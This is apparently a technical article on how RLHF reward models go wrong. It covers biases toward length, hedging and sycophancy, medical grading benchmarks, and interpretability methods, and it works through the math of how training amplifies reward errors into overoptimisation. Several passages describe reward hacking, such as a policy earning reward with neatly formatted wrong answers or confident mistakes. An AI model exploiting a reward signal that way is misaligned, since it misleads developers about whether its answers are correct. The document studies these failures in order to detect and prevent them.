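The DeBERTa model shows why this kind of test is needed. It did no better than chance on answers of similar length, but looked competent when the correct answer was the longer one. The four newer models have the opposite fault and lost 7 to 25 points when the correct answer was long. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected. This matters for a proof or a dosage calculation, where an answer may be longer because it shows every step.

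Hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average across the five models. The result was worse than average on school mathematics, where Skywork-Llama-8B scored a hedged correct answer above an unhedged wrong one only 26.5% of the time. Hedging a wrong answer should raise its score, but on the same problems it did so for this model in only 0.7% of cases. Training against such a score rewards a policy for sounding certain whether or not it is right.

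The reward models agreed with a user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. The three Skywork models did substantially better than DeBERTa, as Fein and colleagues say of the newer models generally, but the AllenAI model's rate was 58%, only slightly lower than DeBERTa's 63%. On school mathematics, the AllenAI model agreed with the wrong suggestion 76% of the time. DeBERTa agreed with right suggestions 60% of the time, so its agreement hardly depended on whether the user was right.

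The order in which a prompt listed the possible answers also affected the scores. On school mathematics, Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy differed by 24 points depending on whether the correct answer came first or last in the sentence listing the answers.

### Subtracting a bias from the activations

Fein and colleagues also tried to remove these biases without retraining. Just before a reward model produces its score, it represents the prompt and answer as a long list of numbers, h, called its activations. To find the part that tracks length, the researchers averaged h over long correct answers, averaged it again over short correct answers, and took the difference. Scaled to length one, this difference is a direction p. They then subtracted the part of h that lies along p:

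h_new = h − α (p · h) p

With α = 1, the subtraction removes that part entirely. If the score is a weighted sum w · h, the correction subtracts α (p · h)(w · p) from it, which at α = 1 is the length direction's full contribution. Suppose p · h is 3 for a long answer and 1 for a short one, and w · p is −0.5. Length then lowers the long answer's score by 1.5 points and the short one's by 0.5. Full subtraction removes both penalties, so the long answer gains one point relative to the short one.

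For hedging, the method reduced the average loss of accuracy from 22.6 points to roughly zero. On long correct answers, it raised the AllenAI model's accuracy from 56.2% to 75.5% and Skywork-Qwen-8B's from 71.0% to 81.4%, while accuracy on short answers hardly changed. If most of the original drop on long answers had come from mistakes introduced by the rewriting, removing the length direction would not have reversed it. Skywork-Llama-8B gained only about two points. DeBERTa's accuracy on long answers fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, because it could not tell right answers from wrong ones without using length.

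The right strength of correction varies between models. In another test, the researchers appended "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and measured the correlation between which label scored highest and whether the reward model had chosen the correct answer. Full subtraction raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B, whose preference for high confidence had been informative.

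Mean accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% after the length correction. The researchers do not consider this a meaningful loss because it is within five points, but five points is also about the gap between first and fifth place on the leaderboard. When they used the corrected scores to choose the best of 64 answers to new school mathematics problems, accuracy rose only slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. They did not train a policy against the corrected scores, and results on a fixed test set cannot guarantee that a bias fix will hold up under that training.

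The same method failed for sycophancy. On BigBench, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, it cut Skywork-Qwen-8B's agreement with wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0%. But on questions the reward model had got wrong by itself, its agreement with correct suggestions also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%. The AllenAI model got worse on both measures on school mathematics, with agreement rising from 76% to 89% for wrong suggestions and falling from 96% to 28% for correct ones.

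A user's suggestion is sometimes good evidence about the answer. The direction that the researchers removed separates agreement from disagreement, whether or not the user is right. Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement overlaps with useful signals in the activations, so subtracting it damages those signals too. A successful correction would have to remove agreement only when the user is wrong, which requires the same judgment of correctness that the reward model is meant to provide.

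### Tests in expert fields

A reward model whose scores don't depend on length or tone may still give high scores to wrong answers about drug interactions. Testing for such errors requires medical questions and people who can grade the answers.

*Med-RewardBench* tests 32 models that can read images, prompting them to judge which of two answers to a question about a medical image is better. Its 1,026 cases cover 13 organ systems. OpenAI's o1 did best, agreeing with doctors 68.9% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. Most of the models built for medicine scored only 51% to 56%. All of the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. The doctors judged creativity and responsiveness as well as accuracy, so the scores don't measure correctness alone.

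Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MedPRMBench*, test a different kind of scorer, a process reward model, which grades each step of an answer instead of the whole. A medical answer can reach the right diagnosis by a bad route. In one of their examples, the reasoning invents a blood test result, relies on it for several steps and still names the right tumour. The benchmark pairs 6,500 correct chains of reasoning with corrupted versions that contain errors of 14 types, and 86 physicians reviewed the material. Its main score averages two F1 scores, one for finding the wrong steps and one for recognising the correct ones. (An F1 score combines the share of cases found with the share of flags that are right.)

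GPT-5.4 scored 75.4%, the highest of the language models prompted to do this. An eight-billion-parameter model that Zheng and colleagues trained on similar material scored 86.6%, but its success depended heavily on the type of error.

| Type of error | Share of wrong steps that the trained grader caught |
|---|---|
| Altered number | 97.5% |
| Irrelevant distractor inserted | 95.5% |
| Missed safety check | 68.8% |
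| Medical fact replaced with a false one | 67.2% |
| Missed prerequisite | 53.4% |

Unlike an altered number, a missing prerequisite, such as a test that should come before a treatment, leaves no visible error in the text. Training on examples with missing prerequisites and missing safety checks raised detection of the former by 7 points and the latter by 20, with slightly more false alarms. The overall score barely reflected either improvement, which is a good reason to report results by type of error.

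Tests of a reward model should also report false alarms. The reasoning model QwQ-32B caught 85.7% of the wrong steps, but it flagged nearly everything and accepted only 15.9% of the correct steps around them. The trained grader raised a false alarm on only 2% of fully correct chains.

These results may be optimistic. The researchers created the errors deliberately, and real errors may be subtler. They also adopted a physician's correction only if at least two of three language models supported it, and dropped 1,600 candidates that failed this vote. That step probably removed some of the errors that are hardest for language models to detect.

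Skill at grading mathematics did not carry over to medicine. The best mathematical step grader caught only 31.7% of the clinical errors. The medical grader transferred better to mathematics, where it beat six of nine mathematical graders on each of two benchmarks.

Code, chemistry and law have much thinner coverage in the general benchmarks. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) notes that the original RewardBench includes pairs of correct and buggy programs. RewardBench 2 has no separate domain for code, although Malik and colleagues found that its mathematics results predicted fairly well how useful a reward model would be for choosing between programs. It has no law domain either, and the few college-level chemistry questions mixed in with its 183 mathematics prompts are too few to measure performance in chemistry. A high general score is therefore not evidence that a reward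 model works well in chemistry or law, and a chemist or lawyer will probably have to write a test for their own field.

### Why a good test score does not guarantee a good policy

A benchmark measures how a reward model ranks a fixed set of answers, but during training the reward model scores new answers from a policy that is being trained to raise those scores. Malik and colleagues measured how well their benchmark predicts results in two uses. One is best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one, without any training. Across 113 reward models and seven tasks, with n = 16, benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers.

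The link between benchmark scores and results was much weaker for PPO. The team trained the same starting policy against 17 reward models. Very poor reward models gave poor results, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies, as long as they suited the starting policy. When the reward models descended from a different language model than the policy did, even high-scoring ones often brought no improvement. One possible reason, raised by Fein and colleagues, is that reward models respond to the writing style of particular language models, though the correlations they found were weak, averaging about 0.1. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* had earlier found a negative correlation between top models' scores on the original RewardBench and the quality of the policies trained against them.

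In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) studied this gap under more controlled conditions. They measured policy regret, which is how much worse a policy turns out when it optimises the learned score instead of the true reward. Since nobody can write down the true reward, they trained ten reward models on the same data with different shares of the labels flipped, then treated each in turn as the true reward for the other nine. Over these 90 pairings, higher accuracy generally went with lower regret, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. The correlations were 0.72 and 0.53 for code prompts alone, and 0.61 and 0.15 for mathematics, where accuracy barely predicted the outcome of PPO. They ran PPO with no KL penalty, which is harsher than normal practice, but randomly flipped labels are a milder fault than mistakes that raters share.

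A simple model shows what accuracy would tell us if errors were random. Suppose the learned score is the true reward, with variance σ_r², plus independent noise, with variance σ², and that both follow a normal distribution. An answer that scores one point higher is then better by d points on average, where

d = σ_r² / (σ_r² + σ²), and accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√d) / π

Accuracies of 60%, 75% and 90% correspond to d of about 0.10, 0.50 and 0.90. In this model, more optimisation always helps, though less efficiently than it should. But Wen and colleagues found that some real pairings with similar accuracy gave very different results, and that in some pairings the true reward fell as optimisation continued, which is called overoptimisation.

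Systematic errors can produce this result at almost any level of accuracy. Suppose that 1 in 100 of the reference model's answers contains a certain mistake, and that the reward model scores these answers above all others but ranks every other pair correctly. About 2% of random pairs include such an answer, so the reward model's accuracy is about 98%, and the formula for random noise would put d above 0.99. But the highest-scoring of 100 answers will contain the mistake 63% of the time, and the highest-scoring of 500 will contain it 99% of the time. Fluri and colleagues (2024) prove more generally in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that low training error does not guarantee low regret.

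A reward model that ranks answers perfectly can still train a policy slowly, because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, whereas training also depends on how far apart they are. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) define reward variance as the variance of the scores over the answers that the current policy gives to a prompt. If a reward model scores three likely answers 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, it may rank them perfectly but provides only a weak training signal. The researchers prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. A thousandfold drop in variance therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer.

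They also prove that training against a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training against one that ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly. In their proof, the inaccurate model ranks at most 2/N of the pairs correctly, where N is the number of possible answers. A model could have that accuracy if it scored one excellent answer far above the rest and ranked all the others in reverse order. Training would still move the policy towards the excellent answer. The proof assumes a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every answer, but the researchers report that experiments with models of up to eight billion parameters agree with the theory.

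The variance of the reward depends on which answers the policy tends to give, so the best reward model for one policy may be a poor choice for another. Even a sound checker, which returns 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, can produce low variance. If the policy is right 1% of the time, the variance is only about 0.01, compared with 0.25 for a policy that is right half the time. For a developer who needs correct answers, though, low variance is less dangerous than a systematic error. Low variance slows training, which the developer can see, whereas a systematic error makes the score rise while the answers get worse.

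A grader can choose answers poorly even when no model has been trained against it. When Zheng and colleagues used their medical step grader alone to choose among 64 candidate solutions, it did worse than a majority vote in five of six settings. Weighting the votes by its scores beat the unweighted majority in all six, by 0.2 to 1.1 points.

### A test procedure for one domain

1. Collect at least 200 prompts of the kind that the policy will train on. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy predicts regret less well when the test prompts differ from those the policy will face. At 80% accuracy, 200 prompts give a margin of error of about 5.5 points either way, and 1,000 give about 2.5.
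2. Have the policy write at least five answers to each prompt, and have an expert or a sound checker mark every answer right or wrong. Wen and colleagues found that, for a fixed total number of answers, more answers per prompt usually predicted regret better than more prompts.
3. Count how often the top-scoring answer is right, using only prompts with at least one right and one wrong answer. Compare the result with a random choice among the same answers.
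4. For each correct answer, write a longer version and a hedged version, and add a user's wrong suggestion to the prompt. Check that the edited answers are still correct, then see how often each one outscores the same wrong answer. Methods that extract a written rubric from a reward model can suggest other properties to vary.
5. Damage correct answers in the ways that matter in the field: change a number or a unit, cite a repealed statute, leave out a safety check. Report the results for each type of damage separately, and include omissions, since an overall score can hide them.
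6. Measure the spread of scores among the policy's answers to each prompt, relative to the reward model's overall range. If the spread is very small on most prompts, expect slow training or try another reward model.
7. Choose the best of 4, 16, 64 and 256 answers by score, and have the expert or checker mark the winners. If accuracy stops rising or falls as the number grows, the reward model is already favouring wrong answers, and PPO, which usually optimises harder, is likely to find more of them.

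## Finding out what a reward model rewards

Tests that change one property at a time can find only the biases a developer thinks to test for. For example, a developer who doesn't suspect that a reward model favours answers that accept the user's premise won't write the pairs of answers that would show it.

A reward model's opacity is a separate problem from its errors. Random mistakes mostly slow training down, while systematic ones train the policy to behave badly, and an accuracy figure doesn't show which kind a reward model makes. A developer who can't tell why the reward model gave a score therefore doesn't know which of its mistakes the policy will learn to exploit.

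### Turning a reward model into a rubric

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade or compare answers, often using a rubric (a written list of criteria). Anyone can read the rubric, but its writers have usually checked it against only a few human preferences. A reward model reflects far more preferences, but its scores come with no explanation. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents Automated Rubric Grader Optimization (ARGO), a method from OpenAI that searches for a rubric that makes a judge choose the same answers as the reward model.

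For each prompt and pair of answers, the reward model gives a probability p that the first answer is better, and the judge with its rubric gives a probability q. ARGO looks for the rubric with the lowest average value of

KL(p ‖ q) = p log(p / q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p) / (1 − q))

This is the same divergence as in the KL penalty, but here it compares the probabilities that the reward model (p) and the judge (q) assign to one answer being better than the other. When q = 0.5, the divergence is 0.005 if p = 0.55 and 0.60 if p = 0.98. The search can therefore reduce the divergence most by explaining the pairs on which the reward model strongly prefers one answer.

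The search repeats four steps:

1. A language model writes candidate rubrics, each with criteria and a scoring scheme. This rubric writer is separate from the chatbot that the reward model is meant to train.
2. A judge, which stays the same throughout, applies each rubric to a set of answer pairs, and the rubric's score is how closely the judge's choices match the reward model's.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the writer more likely to produce rubrics that score well.
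4. The system rewrites the writer's prompt to include what worked and what failed in the last round.

The rubrics became simpler as the search went on. Early ones had many overrides, such as a rule that capped the overall grade at 3 if an answer invented a citation. Later ones dropped most of these rules and matched the reward model better. But they also left the judge to decide how to weigh the criteria, so part of the decision now happened inside the judge, which is opaque like the reward model.

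Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to two chat reward models, one fitted to the preferences of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and the other to those of experts who knew OpenAI's policies well.

| | Rubric for ordinary users | Rubric for policy experts |
|---|---|---|
| First criterion | Addresses the request directly | Delivers exactly what was asked, with few extras |
| Place of accuracy | Fourth of eight, below concrete output | Second of six |
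| The user's premise | Accept it, in a confident tone | Avoid validation that doesn't fit the context |
| Missing information | Penalise a refusal to guess | Prefer one targeted question to a guess |

The rubric for ordinary users placed a high value on concrete output such as code, lists and names, even if it contained "minor inaccuracies". In chemistry, a reward with this preference could favour a complete synthesis route with one wrong quantity over an answer that points out a missing concentration. The preference matches the earlier finding by Hosking and colleagues that factual errors lower crowdworkers' overall ratings much less than refusals do.

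The comparison does not isolate the effect of expertise, because the two groups saw different prompts and answers, as Sodhi and colleagues acknowledge. The experts' knowledge was of company policy, so the result also does not show what a reward model trained on the preferences of chemists or lawyers would reward.

A third reward model compared web pages that had the same content but different designs. Its rubric gave the most weight to content quality, layout and typography, and less to whether the page worked. In one pair, the reward model scored the better-looking page higher even though its buttons were broken. The raters had compared the pages' looks, so the reward model was probably reproducing their preferences. Its score is therefore not a reliable measure of whether a page works, which a program that clicks the buttons could check directly.

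### What an imperfect match leaves out

Rubrics fitted to the reward model's preferences were about 76% accurate on held-out pairs from ordinary users, compared with about 64% for rubrics fitted directly to the users' choices. Sodhi and colleagues suggest that the reward model smooths out noise in the individual choices, which makes its preferences easier to describe. However, they define accuracy as agreement with the reward model. If they used that definition for both figures, the first set of rubrics had an advantage because it was tested against the same kind of label it was fitted to. Neither figure measures how often the chosen answer is correct.

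At 76%, the rubric and the reward model disagree on almost a quarter of pairs. These disagreements matter little if the reward model scores both answers about equally. But if it scores one much higher, it must be responding to something the rubric misses. A developer can sort the disagreements by score gap and read the largest first.

A rubric is especially likely to miss rare features. If a highly rewarded mistake appears in only 2% of random pairs, as in the earlier example, a rubric that omits it loses at most two percentage points of agreement, which the search could easily miss. Reinforcement learning would still reinforce the mistake, because the policy can produce it as often as doing so raises the reward.

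A close match also doesn't prove that the rubric describes what the reward model rewards. If the correct answers in the data are usually longer, a judge instructed to reward correctness will often agree with a reward model that responds only to length. The judge may also detect errors that the reward model can't. For example, it might detect the wrong product of a chemical reaction where the reward model responds only to a confident tone. So when a rubric lists "accuracy", the reward model may be rewarding only the appearance of accuracy. To find out, a developer needs pairs in which the less accurate response looks more accurate, and the rubric at least helps the developer choose which pairs to write.

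### Scoring every one-word answer

ARGO's rubrics depend on which answer pairs someone has collected. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) instead had ten open reward models score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each model scored its whole vocabulary, which is about 128,000 tokens for reward models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2.

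Two reward models from the same developer gave very different rankings. The one built on Gemma scored "LOVE" highest and gave its lowest scores mainly to slurs and words for violence. The one built on Llama scored "freedom" highest and gave many of its lowest scores to fragments of code. Both also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, such as "blacks" and "homosexuals". The researchers suspect that these words appear mostly in rejected answers in the training data, which would make them another spurious feature.

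The researchers then compared the reward models with visitors to a website, who choose which of two things they rank higher. They measured agreement over more than 7,000 items with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.29 between a reward model and the visitors, and 0.55 between two reward models. Ignoring ties, a reward model and the visitors put about 65% of pairs in the same order, and two reward models about 78%. The visitors saw pictures and answered a slightly different question, which may explain part of their disagreement with the models but can't explain why the models disagreed with one another.

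The question about the greatest thing ever has no correct answer, but the same search could test exact knowledge. If the question were "What is the atomic number of iron?", the search would list every wrong one-token answer that scores above "26". An empty list would prove that a threshold just below the score of "26" accepts no wrong one-token answer to that prompt, which no test on a sample of answers can prove. Exhaustive search is infeasible for longer answers, because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows more than 10^50 answers of ten tokens. For these, Christian and colleagues used an optimisation method that finds high-scoring sequences but can't guarantee that it has found the highest.

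### What a reward model inherits

The difference between "love" and "freedom" followed a pattern. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used psychology's lists of words about individual achievement ("agency") and relationships ("communion"). They put 54 versions of the question to ten reward models. When the question asked for something good, reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Gemma did, and those built on Gemma ranked communion words higher. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma group, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama group.

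The same difference already existed in the language models from which developers had built these reward models. To measure it, the researchers used the exact solution to the RLHF objective. With π_ref and β as before, the best policy π* for a reward r satisfies

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + c(x)

where c(x) is the same for every answer to the prompt. Any two language models therefore define an implicit reward, namely the one that would turn the first into the second. The researchers calculated which words the reward would have to favour to turn Gemma into Llama.

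The logarithm alone is misleading for very rare words. If one model gives a word a probability of 10^−12 and the other gives it 10^−9, the logarithm of the ratio is 6.9, although neither model is likely to ever write the word. The researchers therefore multiplied the logarithm by the average of the two probabilities. A word with a probability of 10% in Gemma and 40% in Llama scores 0.25 × 1.39, or about 0.35, while the rare word scores almost zero. Among more than 85,000 shared tokens, "Freedom" ranked first and "Love" ranked second to last, just above a formatting symbol.

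Training on preference data reduced the difference but did not remove it. Christian and colleagues trained reward models from Llama and Gemma on the same 77,000 comparisons with identical settings. The gap narrowed for about the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. With another dataset, the two models came close together after about 100,000 comparisons, but a reward model built on a Qwen model still differed from both. Another team's reward models showed a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, although their method deliberately preserves some of the original language model's abilities.

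These experiments concern values, so they do not show that reward models inherit factual mistakes in the same way. But such inheritance would fit the finding by Malik and colleagues that, in mathematics, the starting model matters far more than the preference data. If reward models do inherit mistakes, a policy and a reward model built from the same language model could share a misconception from pretraining, so that the policy writes the mistake and the reward model scores it highly. A reward model from another family might avoid this, but Malik and colleagues found that such reward models often brought no improvement in PPO.

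### Looking for features in the scores and activations

A developer who has a list of features that might affect a reward model's score can estimate how much each one contributes. Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo mark 19 features, such as harmlessness and eloquence, in the answers from HH-RLHF, and then estimated how many points each feature added with the others held constant. Training on HH-RLHF changed the effect of harmlessness from −0.85 to +2.09 points and reduced that of eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81, so eloquent answers still earned extra reward. This method can't find a feature that is missing from the list.

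Sparse autoencoders can suggest features that nobody listed in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts a model's activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and can approximately reconstruct the activations from that list. Ideally, each nonzero number stands for one recognisable idea.

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on the activations of a reward model for safety. For each feature, they calculated

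s = (a − b) / (a + b + C)

where a is the feature's total activity on preferred answers, b is its total activity on rejected ones, and C is a constant that stops rarely active features from getting extreme values. GPT-4o then read examples of text that activated the features with the largest positive or negative values, and the team kept 32 that it rated as clearly related to safety. When they removed the preference pairs whose labels fitted these features worst and trained a new reward model, its results on a safety benchmark improved. They did not go on to train a policy.

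The labels of such features can mislead, because they are guesses based on the texts that activate each feature. *SparseRM* (2025) examined which features of a Gemma model separate good from bad answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. One of the top ten is labelled "WRONG, untrue remarks". That label would suit a feature that detects false statements, which would be very useful for exact tasks, but it would also suit one that responds to phrases such as "that is a myth", which often appear in true answers.

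A probe tests only whether a reward model's activations contain information about a particular quality. Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for this purpose, MRMBench, in *Probing Preference Representations*. They kept each reward model fixed and trained a simple classifier on its final activations to predict human ratings of six qualities, including correctness, harmlessness and verbosity.

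Correctness was the hardest quality to predict from the activations of nearly every model. When choosing between "incorrect", "partially correct" and "correct", the classifier was right only 28% to 52% of the time. Its best result for correctness was 51.5%, and on the same reward model it reached 87.3% for harmlessness. The activations of these models therefore carry much clearer information about whether an answer is harmful than about whether it is right, at least in a form that a simple classifier can use.

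High probe scores are harder to interpret. In an easier version with only two labels, five reward models all scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, as they would if the classifier always chose the more common label. Even when a probe does detect a property, that shows only that the reward model contains the information. The model could represent correctness perfectly and still give it no weight in the score.

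| Method | What a developer can learn | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| ARGO | Written criteria that reproduce most of the reward model's choices | Rare features, and whether the criteria are the real grounds |
| Scoring every token | The full ranking of one-token answers to a prompt | How longer answers score |
| Comparing starting models | Preferences that existed before any human feedback | Whether mistakes about facts carry over too |
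| Regression on marked features | How many points each listed feature adds | Features missing from the list |
| Sparse autoencoder | Features that nobody had thought of | Whether a feature detects what its label suggests |
| Probe | Whether information about a quality is present | Whether the score uses it |

### Whether a readable reward is safer

Instead of interpreting a finished reward model, a developer can build one whose score is easier to read. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, trained a sparse autoencoder on a Llama model and then calculated the reward directly from its features:

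r(x, y) = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_M z_M

Here z is the activity of each feature and w is its weight. The largest version has about 65,000 features, of which at most 192 are active for any answer, so the score is the exact sum of at most 192 contributions. This version scored 73.6% on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8% for a conventional Skywork model built on Llama. Readability did not reduce accuracy here, although both models are well below the best result of 84.1%.

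A reward score can be flawed even when it is a sum of features that people can read. One positively weighted feature, labelled "calculations and programming", is active on text that looks like a worked calculation, including the box around a final answer. Nothing in its description depends on whether the calculation is right, so a policy could collect this part of the reward with a neatly formatted wrong answer. The readable features also gave no advantage in mathematics. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the trained autoencoder with a randomly initialized layer, overall accuracy fell from 73.6% to 68.4%, but accuracy in mathematics rose slightly, from 63.9% to 64.5%.

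A readable reward is useful in practice mainly because a developer can edit it. When Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of one feature related to safety, the scores of safe answers to risky prompts rose, while the other scores hardly changed. They tested the edit on a fixed set of answers, so the result doesn't show what a policy would learn from the edited reward. A policy might learn to add the phrases that activate the feature to answers that don't need them.

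The same question is open for ARGO's rubrics. Sodhi and colleagues write that it is unclear how reliably editing a criterion can remove an unwanted preference and improve the resulting policy. Their evidence covers only the rubric's agreement with the reward model. They propose training policies against judges that use edited rubrics, then checking both the targeted behaviour and any new faults.

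Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, went further and trained policies against a reward made of readable parts. Their score is also a weighted sum of factors, but no factor or weight can be negative, and training pushes most of them towards zero. One factor therefore can't cancel out another, which makes the total easier to interpret. On a test where the rejected answers were deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and score was 0.12, compared with 0.49 for a standard reward model.

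They then used PPO to train two policies with eight billion parameters each. The table gives each policy's accuracy before and after training.

| Test | Llama 3.1 Instruct | OpenRLHF Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 83.9% → 82.5% | 74.8% → 77.1% |
| Academic exams (MMLU) | 72.3% → 70.7% | 54.5% → 57.5% |
| Writing programs (HumanEval) | 70.1% → 70.7% | 61.0% → 64.6% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 72.8% → 78.2% | 44.9% → 52.4% |
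| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 32.6% → 72.0% | 48.5% → 54.3% |
| Choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | 77.2% → 74.7% | 72.5% → 60.7% |

Both policies became better at following instructions, but the results on exact tasks were mixed. Llama 3.1 got slightly worse at mathematics and exams, and solved only one more programming problem out of 164. The jump on TriviaQA probably came from a change in how the policy presented answers it had already learned, since training on only 20,000 general prompts is unlikely to have added that much knowledge.

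Duan and colleagues' experiment doesn't test whether a person can use a readable reward to correct a policy, because they did not find a faulty factor, change it by hand and train again. A developer could test this on a small scale by training two copies of the same policy, one against the original reward and one against the edited version. An expert or a reliable checker would then grade both copies' answers, including answers to prompts unrelated to the edit.

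## How training amplifies the reward model's errors

If a reward model scores a wrong answer slightly higher than the correct one, training against it can produce a policy that gives the wrong answer almost every time. How far the policy shifts depends on how often the reference model gave the wrong answer, the gap between the two scores, and β, the weight of the KL penalty.

### The policy that maximises the objective

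For a single prompt x, the policy that maximises the training objective is the exact solution that Christian and colleagues used to compare Llama with Gemma:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving this equation for r(x, y) and substituting the result into the objective gives

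E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term on the right is the same for every policy, and the second is zero only if π equals π*. The best policy is therefore π*, which multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(score / β) and rescales the results.

Suppose the reference model gives a hedged correct answer 70% of the time and a confident wrong one 30% of the time, and the reward model scores the wrong answer 1 point higher. The odds of the wrong answer start at 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43, and the best policy multiplies them by exp(1/β).

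| β | Odds multiplied by | Share of wrong answers | KL divergence from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 30% | 0 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 54% | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 76% | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | over 99.9% | 1.20 |

On the Bradley–Terry scale, a reward gap of 1 in favor of the wrong answer means that about 73% of raters would prefer that answer, but a policy trained with β = 0.1 gives it practically every time.

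The penalty does little to stop this, because the reference model already gave the wrong answer fairly often. Always giving that answer produces a divergence of only log(1 / 0.3), or 1.20. At β = 0.1, that means a penalty of 0.12 points, while the average score rises by 0.7. Even a mistake that the reference model made once in 1,000 answers would make up about 96% of answers after training at β = 0.1.

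Some experiments use a far weaker penalty. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, set β to 0.0001, so a score gap of 0.001 has the same effect as a gap of 1 at β = 0.1. Real training runs usually stop well before reaching the exact solution, so the number of training steps also limits the shift. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, point out that benchmarks based on rankings cannot detect such a change in scale.

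The formula amplifies correct preferences as strongly as incorrect ones. Across many prompts like the one above, each with one correct and one wrong answer, the policy's accuracy at a low β approaches the share of prompts on which the reward model ranks the correct answer first. If that share is 80%, training raises accuracy from 70% to 80%. If it is 60%, training lowers accuracy to 60%, even though the reward model is right more often than not.

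### Training past the peak

A real policy can write far more than two answers, and training moves it towards ones that the reference model hardly ever gave. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how this shift affects the quality of the answers. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters instead. With this "gold" model, they labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the better one. They fitted smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to up to 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised answers for each proxy's score and tracked the gold score.

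The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one, two curves fitted the gold score:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d (a − b d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (a − b log d)

Here R is the gain over the initial policy, and a and b are constants that differ between the two methods. The constant a sets the early gain, and b determines how quickly errors in the proxy reduce it.

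The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a / (2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the divergence of the peak. Beyond that point, the gold model scores the policy lower than before training.

For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which grows slowly, from about 1.8 for 16 answers to 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose their formula using results up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed its predictions up to n = 60,000, which is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to the original results. Reinforcement learning reached the same gold score at a much larger divergence, so knowing what divergence is safe for one method is little help in predicting what is safe for the other.

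Larger reward models had a smaller b and led to a higher peak gold score. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. The researchers tried only two policy sizes, so that last result is tentative.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model trained on ordinary answers may learn to score longer ones higher, and continue to do so after extra words have stopped helping. Random errors alone would not explain the fall, because independent, normally distributed noise makes optimisation less efficient but never harmful.

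The gold model supplied the training labels and also scored the results, so the experiment leaves out mistakes in the labels, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. On tasks with exact answers, if raters prefer confident wrong answers, accuracy can fall while a gold score based on their preferences is still rising.

Later work found overoptimisation even without a separate reward model. Direct alignment methods, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), train the policy on preference pairs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve. The paper used GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. Overoptimisation persists because the policy still learns from the same limited comparisons.

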